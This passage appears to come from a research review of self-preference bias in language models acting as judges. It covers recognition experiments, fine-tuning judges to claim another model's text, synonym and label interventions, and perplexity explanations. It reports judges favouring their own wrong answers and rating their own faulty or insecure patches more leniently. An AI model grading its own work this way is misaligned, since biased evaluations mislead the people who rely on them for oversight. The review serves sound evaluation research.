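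The copies trained on recognition may also have kept picking their own summaries when asked which they preferred. Their recognition and preference scores would then rise together even if recognition had no effect on preference. One way to check would be to train a model to recognise its own summaries and then ask it which of two summaries is longer. If it still chose its own when that was the shorter one, it would be ignoring the question. The copies that always answered "1" aren't evidence either way, because averaging over both orders gives them 0.5 on both measures.

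Panickssery and colleagues also measured how recognition and preference correlated across individual pairs of summaries, using Kendall's τ. For two randomly chosen pairs, τ is the probability that the two measures rank them in the same order minus the probability of opposite orders. GPT-3.5 had a τ of 0.41 on XSUM before any fine-tuning, so the measures agreed on the order about 70% of the time. Llama 2's τ was 0.73, even though it recognised its own summaries barely better than chance. The correlation therefore doesn't depend on correct recognition. Whatever makes Llama 2 slightly more likely to claim a summary also makes it slightly more likely to prefer it, whether or not it wrote the summary.

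### Reverse causation and quality

Preference could also cause apparent recognition, because a model might claim whichever summary it considers better as its own. Panickssery and colleagues tried to rule this out by having models compare summaries by the fine-tuned models with summaries by the originals. On average, the fine-tuned models' summaries got a preference score of 0.46, slightly below the even score of 0.5, and only 22% of the combinations of judge and news collection gave them a score above 0.51. The researchers excluded some fine-tuned models whose writing had degraded, in some cases to summaries containing only the characters "1" and "2".

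This check shows that fine-tuning did not raise self-preference by making the models write better summaries, but it leaves open how a model decides which summary it wrote. If a model identifies whichever summary it prefers as its own, it will score above chance on recognition whenever it prefers its own text, whether or not that preference is justified.

The experiments also do not firmly control for quality. The conference version of the paper added 900 comparisons by 20 people, who preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. GPT-4's preference scores for its own summaries were higher, at 0.705 on XSUM and 0.912 on CNN/DailyMail. But those scores also include comparisons with the human-written summaries, which GPT-4 rated lowest and the 20 people did not judge.

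Panickssery and colleagues also argue indirectly for self-preference. When two models each compare their own summaries with the other's, their preference scores for their own add up to more than 1, which suggests that each favours itself on some articles. The scores of two fair judges that agreed would add up to exactly 1. But the sum can also exceed 1 without any bias if one judge guesses. For example, GPT-4 might correctly give its better summaries a score of 0.6, while GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.5 because it can't tell which are better, for a total of 1.1.

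The re-test by Roytburg and colleagues weakens the claim further. GPT-4 gave its own losing summaries less credit than other models' losing summaries. GPT-3.5 did the same, by 22.2 points on CNN/DailyMail and 19.8 on XSUM. The summaries substituted for GPT-3.5's own came from small models such as Llama-3.1-8B, so the objection that much stronger models wrote the substitutes applies less to GPT-3.5 than to GPT-4.

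If GPT-4 can often recognise its own summaries but gives the losing ones no extra credit, recognition doesn't automatically lead to unwarranted self-preference. But GPT-4's results come from only 59 losing summaries from CNN/DailyMail and 104 from XSUM. The re-test also used the original GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it doesn't show what happens after a model has been trained to recognise itself.

### Two studies that found no consistent recognition

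News summaries are short and leave little room for a distinctive style. Davidson and colleagues instead asked ten models to write "security questions", whose answers should help a model tell whether another copy of itself had replied. Some questions asked for an invented creature or object with three unusual powers, and others for a poem or the number of times a letter appears in a sentence. All ten models then answered a sample of these questions without being told their purpose, and the researchers removed answers that named a model or its developer.

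Each model gave more than 45,000 verdicts on which of two, three or five answers was its own. The models did no better on questions they had written, so they had no special knowledge of what would distinguish their answers. At most five of the ten models exceeded 70% accuracy on any one question.

Two models did better than chance even without the most obvious clues. When answers were limited to 100 words and contained no preamble or refusal, Llama 3 70B picked its own 67% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 62%, while GPT-3.5 managed only 41% and Cohere's Command R+ only 37%. Llama 3 70B's accuracy rose to 88% when its answer included a refusal. Davidson and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences teaches models to treat the best available answer as the one they would have given.

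Bai and colleagues tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on one text at a time. The texts were stories, explanations and opinion essays, 1,000 of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words. In one task, each model had to classify texts as its own or not. Each had written a tenth of the texts, so always answering no would have been right 90% of the time. Average accuracy was lower, at 82.1% on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones.

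In the other task, models had to pick the author of a text from a list of all ten models, and they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, which is about chance. They named a GPT or Claude model in 94.0% of guesses about the shorter texts and 97.7% about the longer ones, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, several models linked good writing to the best-known developers. Telling the models that one of the ten had written the text barely helped with either task.

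A model can score below 90% on the yes/no task and still have some ability to recognise its own text. Only a tenth of the texts are its own, so always saying no would be 90% accurate. Suppose a model says yes to 40% of its own texts and 20% of the others. It can tell them apart to some extent, but its accuracy is only 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 80% = 76%. If the two groups counted equally, its accuracy would be the average of 40% and 80%, or 60%, with chance at 50%.

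To name the author, a model must also connect a style with a name it may never have seen. GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake name in some of its reasoning, and it refused to claim texts when unsure. A model may therefore fail the task even if it can recognise its own style. Internal measurements might detect recognition that prompts miss. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) finds that five models are less uncertain about the next token when reading their own text, and *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) looks for signs of authorship in models' activations.

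Bai and colleagues conclude that recognition is probably not the main cause of self-preference and that familiar style is a more plausible one. They didn't measure the ten models' preferences, so their conclusion depends on whether models in general fail to recognise their own text.

### Why the format changes the result

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether earlier studies disagreed because they asked the question in different ways. It used up to 21 models and 250 prompts covering summaries of how-to articles, everyday requests, sensitive questions and programming. The models saw either one text or a pair, presented either inside the user's message or as if the model had written them in earlier replies. For single texts, the study gave equal weight to a model's own texts and those by others, which avoids the problem with the 90% baseline.

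The researchers also accounted for differences in strength between the judge and the other model. They used ratings from Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, and fitted a line for each format:

accuracy = accuracy against an equally rated model + slope × (judge's rating − other model's rating)

For pairs of texts inside the user's message, fitted accuracy fell by 15 percentage points for every 100 points that the other model's rating rose. GPT-4o Mini's fitted accuracy was 58% against an equally rated model. It would be 43% against a model rated 100 points higher, so GPT-4o Mini would pick the stronger model's text as its own more often than it picked the text it wrote.

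An accuracy well below 50% means that a judge can tell two texts apart but picks the wrong one as its own. The weaker models in these tests could therefore often distinguish the texts, but they were choosing the better one. Differences in rating explained 23% to 34% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the format.

The next table gives the average fitted accuracy against an equally rated model. Some models count as two judges because the researchers tested them with and without written reasoning.

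| What the judge saw | Accuracy | Judges clearly above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Two texts in the user's message | 59.9% | 17 of 23 |
| One text in the user's message | 54.0% | 19 of 23 |
| Two texts as its own earlier replies | 59.8% | 9 of 12 |
| One text as its own earlier reply | 51.6% | 8 of 12 |

On average, models recognise their own text better when they have two texts to compare, which explains part of the difference between the positive results for GPT-4's summaries and the negative results of Bai and colleagues. But the effect varies widely between models. With texts in the user's message, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a fitted accuracy of 75.0% with two texts and 51.4% with one, while GPT-4.1 had 53.0% with two and 60.1% with one. GPT-4.1 had shown no recognition when Bai and colleagues asked it to name authors, so whether a model appears to recognise its own text can depend on the test.

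Recognition accuracy also depends on the text that a model's own is compared with. In a 2024 benchmark by Laine and colleagues, models had to tell their own text from a person's, the comparison on which all three models in the news experiments did best. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the benchmark's results as mixed, with some models clearly above chance. The task can also reverse the models' ranking. Panickssery and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with ten-sentence fables in which GPT-3.5 recognised its own text more accurately than GPT-4, whose accuracy was below 50%.

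Models sometimes recognise their own text from simple clues, such as refusals or length. St. Amand and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 120B refused most of the sensitive questions, which made its answers easier to recognise when shown one at a time. They also cite work showing that Llama 3 8B could tell its text from similar models' text, but did worse once the texts had similar lengths. Their own experiments did not control for length or correctness.

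Even an accuracy above 50% against an equally rated model doesn't prove recognition. Two models with equal overall ratings may differ in quality on a particular task, and a judge may also consider its own style the best. If it claims whichever text it considers best, it could choose its own more than half the time without recognising it. The results fit this explanation. When models saw two texts, how often they preferred their own accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how often they claimed it, depending on the task. When they saw one text, it accounted for 4% to 75%.

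The newest models in these comparisons date from 2025. Stronger models generally recognised their own text more accurately, but much of that advantage disappeared when the researchers compared only models with similar ratings. Models released in 2026 may therefore be better at recognising their own text mainly when the other text comes from a weaker model.

### Training a judge to claim another model's text

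St. Amand and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B to recognise their own text. Afterwards, the models preferred their own text more often, by a median of 25 percentage points for pairs and 7 for single texts. The researchers then had the models rank several models' answers to AlpacaEval requests. After training on pairs of everyday answers, GPT-OSS ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher than before, and Qwen ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama ranked its own answers lower after five of the seven kinds of training.

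This rise in self-preference might have come from greater sensitivity to style in general. To test that, St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS to label Qwen's text as its own, and Qwen to do the same with text by the larger GPT-OSS 120B. If recognition affects preference, each judge should then favour the model whose text it had learned to mislabel. GPT-OSS ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher than before, and Qwen ranked GPT-OSS 120B's answers 0.33 places higher.

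This is the best evidence so far that changing which text a model claims as its own can change which text it prefers. Ranking several answers is a different task from identifying which of two is its own, so a model would be less likely to repeat a learned answer than in the experiments with news summaries. Still, the effect was strongest when the training resembled the judging task, so GPT-OSS may have learned to choose Qwen's style whenever it compared answers, whether or not it treated the text as its own.

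Training GPT-OSS to pick Qwen's answers when asked "Which answer did Qwen write?" would separate the two explanations. GPT-OSS would learn the same distinction without labelling the answers as its own. If its ranking of Qwen's answers rose just as much, the rise would not depend on GPT-OSS identifying them as its own. If the ranking stayed the same, the claim that self-recognition causes self-preference would be much stronger.

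The training results also don't explain the self-preference that models show without such training. A judge trained to identify a certain style may respond to it more strongly than an ordinary judge. St. Amand and colleagues suggest that models might learn this skill by accident from training on similar tasks, but they have not shown that this happens in ordinary development. They also did not test whether the trained judges' rankings became less accurate.

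### Recognition between versions and related models

There is little direct evidence on whether a model can tell its own text from that of an older or newer version. GPT-3.5 had difficulty telling its summaries from those of its successor, GPT-4. But Llama 2, which comes from a different developer, could not tell its summaries from GPT-4's either, so the difference in ability between each model and GPT-4 may alone explain both failures.

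Related models tend to write alike. Davidson and colleagues compared the ten models' answers using MAUVE, which measures how closely two collections of text resemble each other. Answers from models in the same family were generally similar, except for those from Claude 3 Opus. This similarity should make related models harder to tell apart, but their writing can still differ. GPT-OSS 120B could too easily distinguish the text of the smaller GPT-OSS 20B from its own, so St. Amand and colleagues had Qwen imitate the larger model.

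When St. Amand and colleagues limited their comparison to models of similar ability, keeping only pairs within 20 rating points of each other, a larger share of the pairs came from the same developer. This makes it harder to isolate the effect of family. Shared data and training methods could make recognition harder in those pairs or affect it in other ways, but there were too few pairs to tell. They also left open whether "self" should include, for example, other models from the same family, because the correct answers in their study always referred to one particular model.

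There is no sign in the results on wrong answers that judges treat text from other models in their family as their own. If they did, a related model's wrong answer would get nearly as many votes as the judge's own, and excluding related models from the comparison should increase the measured self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues excluded substitutes from the judge's family, the average excess rose only from 2.0 to 2.3 percentage points. This average covers many judges and tasks, so it could hide an effect in some families.

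Models can usually name the family they belong to. When Bai and colleagues asked each of their ten models ten times who it was, nine always named the right family, while Zhipu's GLM-4.5 identified itself as Claude half the time. The models still could not recognise their own family's texts, and they did no better in a small preliminary test in which they had to name only the family. GPT-5 attributed the phrase "not merely X but Y" in a Gemini text to Claude, though Gemini used "not merely" more often than any of the other models. A model's judgements about another model's style may therefore be wrong.

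Further training can also remove any ability a model has to recognise its own text. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment, where training on narrow material makes a model misbehave more broadly. With one exception, this training reduced self-recognition to near chance. Training on self-recognition afterwards largely reversed the misbehaviour, but so did training on correct medical or financial answers. The loss of recognition may therefore be part of a more general disruption, and these results don't show that a model needs to recognise itself to behave well.

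These results suggest that an older model judging a more capable successor might claim the successor's text more often than its own, either because the text resembles its own style or because the text is better. One could test which by comparing how often the older model claims text from the successor and from an unrelated model of equal ability. If it claimed the successor's text more often, even when the two models' answers were equally good, the similarity in style would be the likely reason. If it claimed both equally often, it would probably be choosing the better answer.

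## Experiments that change the wording or the stated author

Fine-tuning a judge to recognise a style changes the judge, so any shift in its preferences can have several causes. A cleaner test keeps the judge the same and changes the cues to authorship, either by altering a few words of an answer or by telling the judge who wrote it. If the verdict changes even though the answer is as good as before, the cue is probably the cause.

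### Replacing two words

Mahbub and Feng used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles of around 4,200 words. Five models answered 2,086 questions, giving a short reason for each choice. The same models then judged pairs of answers with access to the passage. The researchers kept only pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers changed. They were most interested in cases where the judge's own answer was wrong.

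In those cases, the three larger models (Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) tended to stick with their wrong answers, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B did not. Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiment with Scout and the two small models, comparing how often each judge voted for its own wrong answers with how often it voted for other models' wrong answers. Scout voted for its own 6.5 points more often, while the two small models voted for their own 6.5 and 7.6 points less often. The rerun did not include Maverick or DeepSeek-V3 as judges, so the equivalent difference for them is unknown.

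Mahbub and Feng found a correlation of 0.63 between claiming a wrong answer and preferring it. A judge that claims whichever answer it agrees with would produce the same correlation, so they also intervened on the text. Llama 3.3 70B picked two words in the judge's answer and replaced them with synonyms, while the rival's answer stayed as it was. The judges then recognised their own answers less often and chose the rival's correct answer more often. Four further judges showed the same pattern:

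| Judge | Chose the rival's correct answer: before, after | Recognised its own answer: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8%, 33.5% | 8.3%, 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8%, 32.2% | 67.0%, 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3%, 31.4% | 76.2%, 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6%, 63.9% | 46.2%, 42.8% |

The gains are modest, and three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two times in three. Mistral Small gained the most, even though it hardly ever identified its own answer before the synonyms were introduced. Its gain probably did not come from a change in its ability to say which answer it had written.

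A clumsy synonym could also have made the judge's answer worse. To check, Mahbub and Feng hired 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after the change, and these readers saw no difference in quality. The judges' preferences also changed more when the altered answer was their own than when they compared altered answers by other models. The effect therefore depends on authorship, but recognition is only one possible explanation. A model's answer consists of words to which the model assigned high probability, so another model's synonym makes the text less probable, particularly for the model that wrote it.

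The synonyms can also lead a judge to reject its own answer when that answer is right. Counting both these cases and those where the judge's own answer is wrong, accuracy rose for six of nine judges. The largest drop was 2.8%, for DeepSeek-V3, even though it was one of the judges that most needed correcting.

A smaller test with computer programs also separates preference from recognition. Another model rewrote faulty programs by Llama 3.3 70B in a different coding style without changing their output. Llama then chose GPT-3.5's correct program in 54.5% of cases, up from 22.7%, but its rate of recognising its own program barely changed, from 13.6% to 14.3%. The 54.5% and 22.7% figures match 12 and 5 programs out of 22, so the sample is probably tiny. The restyling made no difference against some other opponents.

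### When the judge rewrites its rival's answer

Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own wording. This should have removed any advantage that came from wording, but recognition and harmful self-preference both went up.

They argue that the judge relies on content once style no longer distinguishes the answers. It prefers the answer that defends the option it considers correct, and it picks the same answer when asked which one it wrote. This is to be expected in this experiment, because the judge chose that option when it answered the question and is likely to choose it again, whichever model defends it. Mahbub and Feng conclude that nobody can remove self-preference completely, because the judge's verdicts would then have to be independent of what it considers correct.

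A judge's agreement with an answer explains why a preference remains after the style is removed, but not why the preference grew. A judge may paraphrase an argument badly when it disagrees with the conclusion. The human raters checked the synonyms but not the paraphrases, so the rival's correct answer may have become less convincing. This could also explain why self-preference fell when Chen, Wang and colleagues had an outside model rewrite both answers.

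Mahbub and Feng then swapped the reasoning between the two answers to test a judge's preference for its own style against its preference for its own opinion. The judge saw its own wrong option with the rival's reasoning, and the rival's correct option with reasoning the judge had written. The three larger models moved towards the correct option, while the two smaller ones moved further towards their original mistake. The researchers take this as a sign that stronger models recognise their own writing and prefer it even to their own opinion.

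But differences in reasoning quality would produce the same split. The larger models probably wrote better explanations than most of their rivals in this group, and the smaller models wrote worse ones. A judge that chose the better argument would favor its own reasoning if it was a strong model and its rival's if it was a weak one.

### Labels on selections without any prose

Any rewriting of prose changes its style, opinions and quality together. Chae, Kim and colleagues avoided prose in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They gave ten models a pool of 200 one-sentence constraints for a story, covering events, style, characters and setting. Each model selected 20 as the most useful for a single story, and did so 30 times, for a total of 300 lists. Nobody wrote the stories, so the judges scored the lists themselves from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, whether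 the story would be worth telling, and "dimensionality", meaning how much the constraints depend on one another.

A simple classifier could still identify which model wrote a list 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. GPT-5.5 was the most consistent, with any two of its lists sharing roughly 11 or 12 constraints. Mistral Large 3's lists overlapped only slightly more than if it had picked constraints at random.

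In the blind test, each judge scored every list three times without being told who had chosen it. Chae and colleagues fitted this model to the 9,000 results:

score = judge's usual level + selecting model's usual quality + quality of this list + β × own

Here "own" is 1 if the judge chose the list and 0 otherwise, so β is the extra credit a judge gives its own lists. With all ten judges, β was +0.181. Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly every list the same marks, β was +0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06).

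The researchers had a good reason to drop two judges, even though they did so after seeing the scores. A judge that gives every list about 5.5 will seem to favour itself if the other judges mark its lists low, because the statistical model predicts that it will mark them low too. The researchers also ran the analysis with all ten judges, letting β differ between them. The average β was then no longer distinguishable from zero, but β varied between judges with a standard deviation of 0.41 points. Some judges may therefore favour their own lists while others mark theirs down, which the average of +0.003 would hide.

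This result limits how far agreement can explain self-preference. Each judge had picked its own lists as the most useful, so a general tendency to favour its own opinions should have appeared here. Perhaps these choices were too unstable to count as opinions, since the lists varied so much from one run to the next. A multiple-choice answer or a treatment recommendation is a much more definite commitment.

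For the labelled test, Chae and colleagues paired one of the judge's own lists with another model's list that the judge had scored almost the same when blind. The average scores differed by at most 0.25 points and the scores on each criterion by at most 1. There were 40 such pairs per judge. The judge then scored each list separately, once with a prompt that called it "your own selection" and once with a prompt that attributed it to "another language model". Half the labels were false. Crossing the label with the true source gives four conditions, with these average scores:

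| Who chose the list | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Changing only the label (across a row) changes the score by about 0.43 points, while changing only the true source (down a column) changes it by at most 0.02. The second difference is small by design, because the researchers chose lists that the judge had already scored alike. This matching does not explain the first difference, which compares the same list under two labels. The label effect ranged from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for dimensionality.

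All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "another language model" label, but much of the gap came from lower scores under the second label. Compared with the blind scores, the "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.15 points and the "another language model" label lowered them by 0.28. GPT-5.5 did not raise its scores for lists labeled as its own, but lowered them by 0.34 for lists labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores by 0.28 for lists labeled as its own and barely lowered them for the others. No label named a human author, so part of the penalty could reflect a bias against language models as storytellers.

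The label's wording may also matter. The judge was told that it had earlier made the selection "as most useful for writing a single fictional narrative". A low score would contradict the view that the prompt attributed to the judge, so some of the effect could come from a tendency to stay consistent.

Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled test with 90 research proposals, after Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten them all in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale, less than half the effect on the lists, which were scored on a shorter scale. It raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered those for feasibility by 0.12. This pattern looks more like a stereotype of the model's own ideas as exciting but hard to carry out than like simple flattery.

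### Giving a model a false name

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) used prompts to mislead models about their own identity, rather than labels to mislead them about who wrote a text. In the main task, a word association test, the model saw the names of two models, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and had to put one of the names after each word.

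On the public website, GPT-4o matched its own name with pleasant words and its rival's with unpleasant words more than 90% of the time. Through OpenAI's API, which researchers normally use, the rate was 51% to 53%, about chance. The likely reason is that the website's system prompt begins by telling the model that it is ChatGPT, and the API omits that line. Without such a line, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash readily answered that they were Claude 2.0 when asked which version of Claude they were.

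Lehr and colleagues then added the missing line, using either the model's real name or its rival's. The table shows how often the model's answers favoured its real name.

| Model and comparison | Told its real name | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT over Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, GPT over Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini over GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini over Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |

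The preference follows the model's assigned identity rather than its true one. It also appeared with an invented model called Kingo, which had no existing reputation. The prompt "You are ChatGPT" produced a preference for GPT, but "You are not ChatGPT" did not, so mentioning the name was not enough.

The models could have been role-playing. Lehr and colleagues tried to rule this out by adding an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, which did not change Gemini's preference. This is weak evidence, because a model can role-play as ChatGPT and still fail to be neutral. Whether the models were role-playing makes little difference to anyone who relies on their verdicts, provided the bias affects real judgements.

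Ratings also shifted towards the assigned identity, though the effect was much milder. The researchers asked for ratings of a job candidate who praised a particular model, and of a security product and a medical chatbot that each used one. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the safety of a GPT-powered chatbot at 4.77 and a Gemini-powered one at 4.61. When told it was Gemini, it rated them at 4.57 and 5.12. The ratings favoured the assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests. But Gemini preferred Google's chief executive to OpenAI's about 95% of the time, whichever model it was told it was.

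None of these tests asked a model to judge text it had written. They show that stating an identity can make a model prefer whatever the prompt connects with that identity. A judge that receives two unlabelled answers is given no such connection.

### Text in the judge's own turn

A prompt can also imply authorship without stating it. Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the model's. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) compared ratings of the same work in different turns. In the baseline, a user's message in a new conversation contained the work and asked for a rating. In the other formats, the work appeared in the model's own earlier turn, or the model produced and rated it in one reply.

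One test used patches for real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, where running the project's tests shows whether a patch works. In the baseline, a working patch got a higher rating than a faulty one in 99% of possible pairings. This fell to 92% when the patch appeared in the model's earlier turn, and to 89% when the model rated the patch in the same reply that contained it. Ratings rose most for faulty patches, which made the ratings less informative. Letting the model reason for longer did not reliably help.

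The position mattered mainly when the model really had written the patch. GPT-5 became worse at rating its own patches, but when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same formats, the figure stayed at 99%. This comparison changes both the judge and whether the judge wrote the patch, but across many pairs of models, the rise in ratings was also largest when the judge and author were the same. Seven of ten models rated essays they had not written as more harmful when the essays appeared in the model's own turn.

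Telling a model who wrote a patch changed its ratings very little. Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure patches in a new conversation and either told the model that it had written them, told it that another model had, or did not name an author. A model's average ratings under the three wordings usually differed by no more than 0.5 points on a ten-point scale.

Neither familiar style nor a shared mistake can easily explain the leniency, because either would also raise the same judge's rating of the same text in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues suggest that the models somehow recognise their own work. However, when St. Amand and colleagues placed texts in a model's earlier turns, the model became no better at identifying which one it had written. The leniency may instead come from a tendency to stay consistent with the conversation so far, which is stronger when the earlier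 turn reads like something the model would say.

Guey and Bougault also kept the model's draft in the conversation but found no extra resistance to correct edits, perhaps because the errors in the draft were easier to spot than a fault in a patch.

### Why a label matters in one study and not in another

Khullar and colleagues found that a label alone doesn't change the score, but their results don't rule out a small effect like the one Chae and colleagues found for research proposals. In Chae and colleagues' study, the label moved the scores of research proposals by about 2% of the range, and those of story lists by about 7% (0.43 points on a scale that spans six). Khullar and colleagues reported differences of up to 0.5 on a ten-point scale, which leaves room for an effect of 2%, and nearly for one of 7%. They did rule out a large effect of the label, such as the one they found for position.

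The tasks also differ. Whether 20 story constraints are original is a matter of taste, so a judge with little other evidence may rely on the label. A security hole in a patch is firmer evidence. The proposals fit this pattern only partly, because the label most clearly affected ratings of novelty and excitement but also shifted ratings of feasibility.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, naming every author slightly reduced self-preference, but the labels gave model names and never said "your own". A judge that has not been told its name may not connect "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself. Model names also carry reputations. Chae and colleagues cite an experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which the label "Claude" raised scores from all three judges and "Gemini" lowered them, so Claude seemed to favour itself and Gemini seemed to underrate itself. The clinical panel's rank difference cancels out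 any reaction to a name that all judges share.

Without any label, the clinical judges favoured their own answers, while the judges of story lists on average did not. The clinical answers contained prose and medical opinions, and the lists contained neither. This suggests that blind self-preference comes from something in the text itself, and that labels create a separate bias that can add to it or work against it.

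### Hiding who wrote the answer

Leaving out labels that name a text's author removes the bias those labels create and has no drawback. The most important label to leave out is any statement that the text is the judge's own, which a system can easily introduce when a model reviews and revises its drafts. Putting the work in a new conversation, inside the user's message, also helps. Khullar and colleagues recommend this even though continuing the old conversation is cheaper. They also warn developers against testing a judge only on other models' work, where its leniency toward its own work may not appear.

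The clinical judges saw no model names and were told not to infer which model had written an answer, but they still favoured their own answers. Neither step removes the clues in a text to who wrote it.

Replacing two words in an answer with synonyms slightly reduces self-preference, but it can make a strong judge somewhat less accurate. Paraphrasing the whole answer can damage its argument, especially if the judge writes the paraphrase. Rewriting can't hide an opinion that the judge shares unless it changes what the answer says. Mahbub and Feng therefore recommend that models not judge their own answers and that several judges vote, though voting doesn't correct mistakes that the judges share.

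## Text likelihood and internal activations as explanations

Replacing two words with synonyms makes an answer less probable to the model that wrote it, which could be why the model then favours it less. On this account, a judge favours any text it finds probable, whoever wrote it. Its own text is usually the most probable, so it can favour that text without recognising it as its own.

### Measuring how probable a text is

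Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities of a text's n tokens gives a score that doesn't fall just because the text is long:

mean log-probability = (1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

perplexity = exp(−mean log-probability)

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model has to choose from at each step. In this invented example, each word is one token:

| Sentence | Probability of each word | Mean log-probability | Perplexity |
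|---|---|---|---|
| I hope this helps | 0.25, 0.5, 0.625, 0.8 | −0.69 | 2 |
| I trust this suffices | 0.25, 0.04, 0.4, 0.4 | −1.61 | 5 |

The sentences mean almost the same thing, but a judge that favours probable text would prefer the first. *Who Judges Matters* reports a nearly as wide gap between answers from related models, which have a perplexity of about 2, and answers from unrelated models, which have a perplexity of about 4.

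A model does not always assign the highest probability to its own text. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, compared the perplexity of texts by Llama 3 8B and by other authors. (Nina Panickssery is not the Panickssery who led the study of news summaries.) Llama 3's summaries had lower perplexity than the human ones in 80% of pairs from CNN/DailyMail, but in only 54% from XSUM. Compared with Llama 2 13B's summaries, they had lower perplexity in 46% and 53% of pairs, so a preference for more likely text would do little to make Llama 3 favor its own summaries over Llama 2's.

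### Judges and people at the same perplexity

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the likelihood account on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 dialogues in which a person compared answers from two models. They first measured the self-preference of eight judges that had also written some of the answers:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | the person did too) − P(judge picks the other answer | the person did too)

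GPT-4 picked its own answer in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases where people preferred it, or 94.5%. When people preferred the other answer, GPT-4 agreed in only 118 of 278 cases, or 42.5%. The difference between these rates gives GPT-4 a bias of 0.520, the highest of the eight judges. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, two small open chatbots, also showed a clear bias, while three other judges slightly underrated their own answers.

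This measure can make a fair judge look biased when the judge's own answers are usually better than the alternatives. Suppose a judge's answers are better in 95 of 100 pairs, and people pick the worse answer 10% of the time. People will prefer the judge's answer in 86 pairs and the other answer in 14, but they will be mistaken in 9.5 of those 14. A judge that always chose correctly would agree with people in 99% of the 86 pairs and 32% of the 14, for a bias of 0.67. People preferred GPT-4's answers in 88% of its pairs, so human error could account for much of its score.

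In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4's answer began with a disclaimer that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5's answer was just a list. The human voter and GPT-3.5 chose the plain list, but GPT-4 chose its own answer. Familiar wording could explain GPT-4's choice, but so could a preference for answers that state their limits.

To test likelihood as an explanation, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. Within each group, they compared how often a judge chose a given answer as the winner with how often human voters did. If people chose the more probable (lower-perplexity) answer 55% of the time and the judge chose it 70% of the time, the judge would be overrating probable text by 15 percentage points. Of the six judges whose probabilities the researchers could obtain, four favoured low-perplexity answers clearly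 more than people did.

They then separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs of answers by two other models. For the same four judges, the win rate at a given difference in perplexity was similar in both groups. The judges therefore favored low-perplexity text about as much when another model had written it, as they should if the likelihood account is right.

The main gap in this evidence is that the probabilities needed for the test were not available for GPT-4, which had the highest bias. Several of the judges that could be tested had little self-preference to explain. Wataoka and colleagues also found that newer Llama models, up to Llama 3.1, favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did. But those models had written none of the answers, so the result does not show that a preference for probable text causes self-preference.

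Low perplexity may also correlate with features that judges value for other reasons. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that a model may assign a text low probability because it doesn't understand the subject. The model might then give the text a lower score for that reason, regardless of its style.

### Tests on newer judges

Pombal and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine newer open models grading yes/no criteria. They sorted the outputs each judge graded into four groups by perplexity. If likelihood fully explained self-preference, a judge would treat its own outputs like other outputs of the same perplexity. But in the lowest-perplexity group, judges wrongly passed their own code 1.48 times as often as unrelated models' code (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61). The ratio was 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for IFEval. The other groups had too few of the judges' own outputs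 for reliable ratios.

These groups are broad, so a judge's own code may still have been the most probable in its group. Length may also matter, since the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own programs and 5.32 for the longest quarter.

Pombal and colleagues also prompted each judge to identify which outputs it had written. On the coding task, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own programs that it labeled as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. Recognition could explain this large difference, but so could a judge being more likely to label code as its own when the code looks correct, since it would also wrongly pass that code for looking correct.

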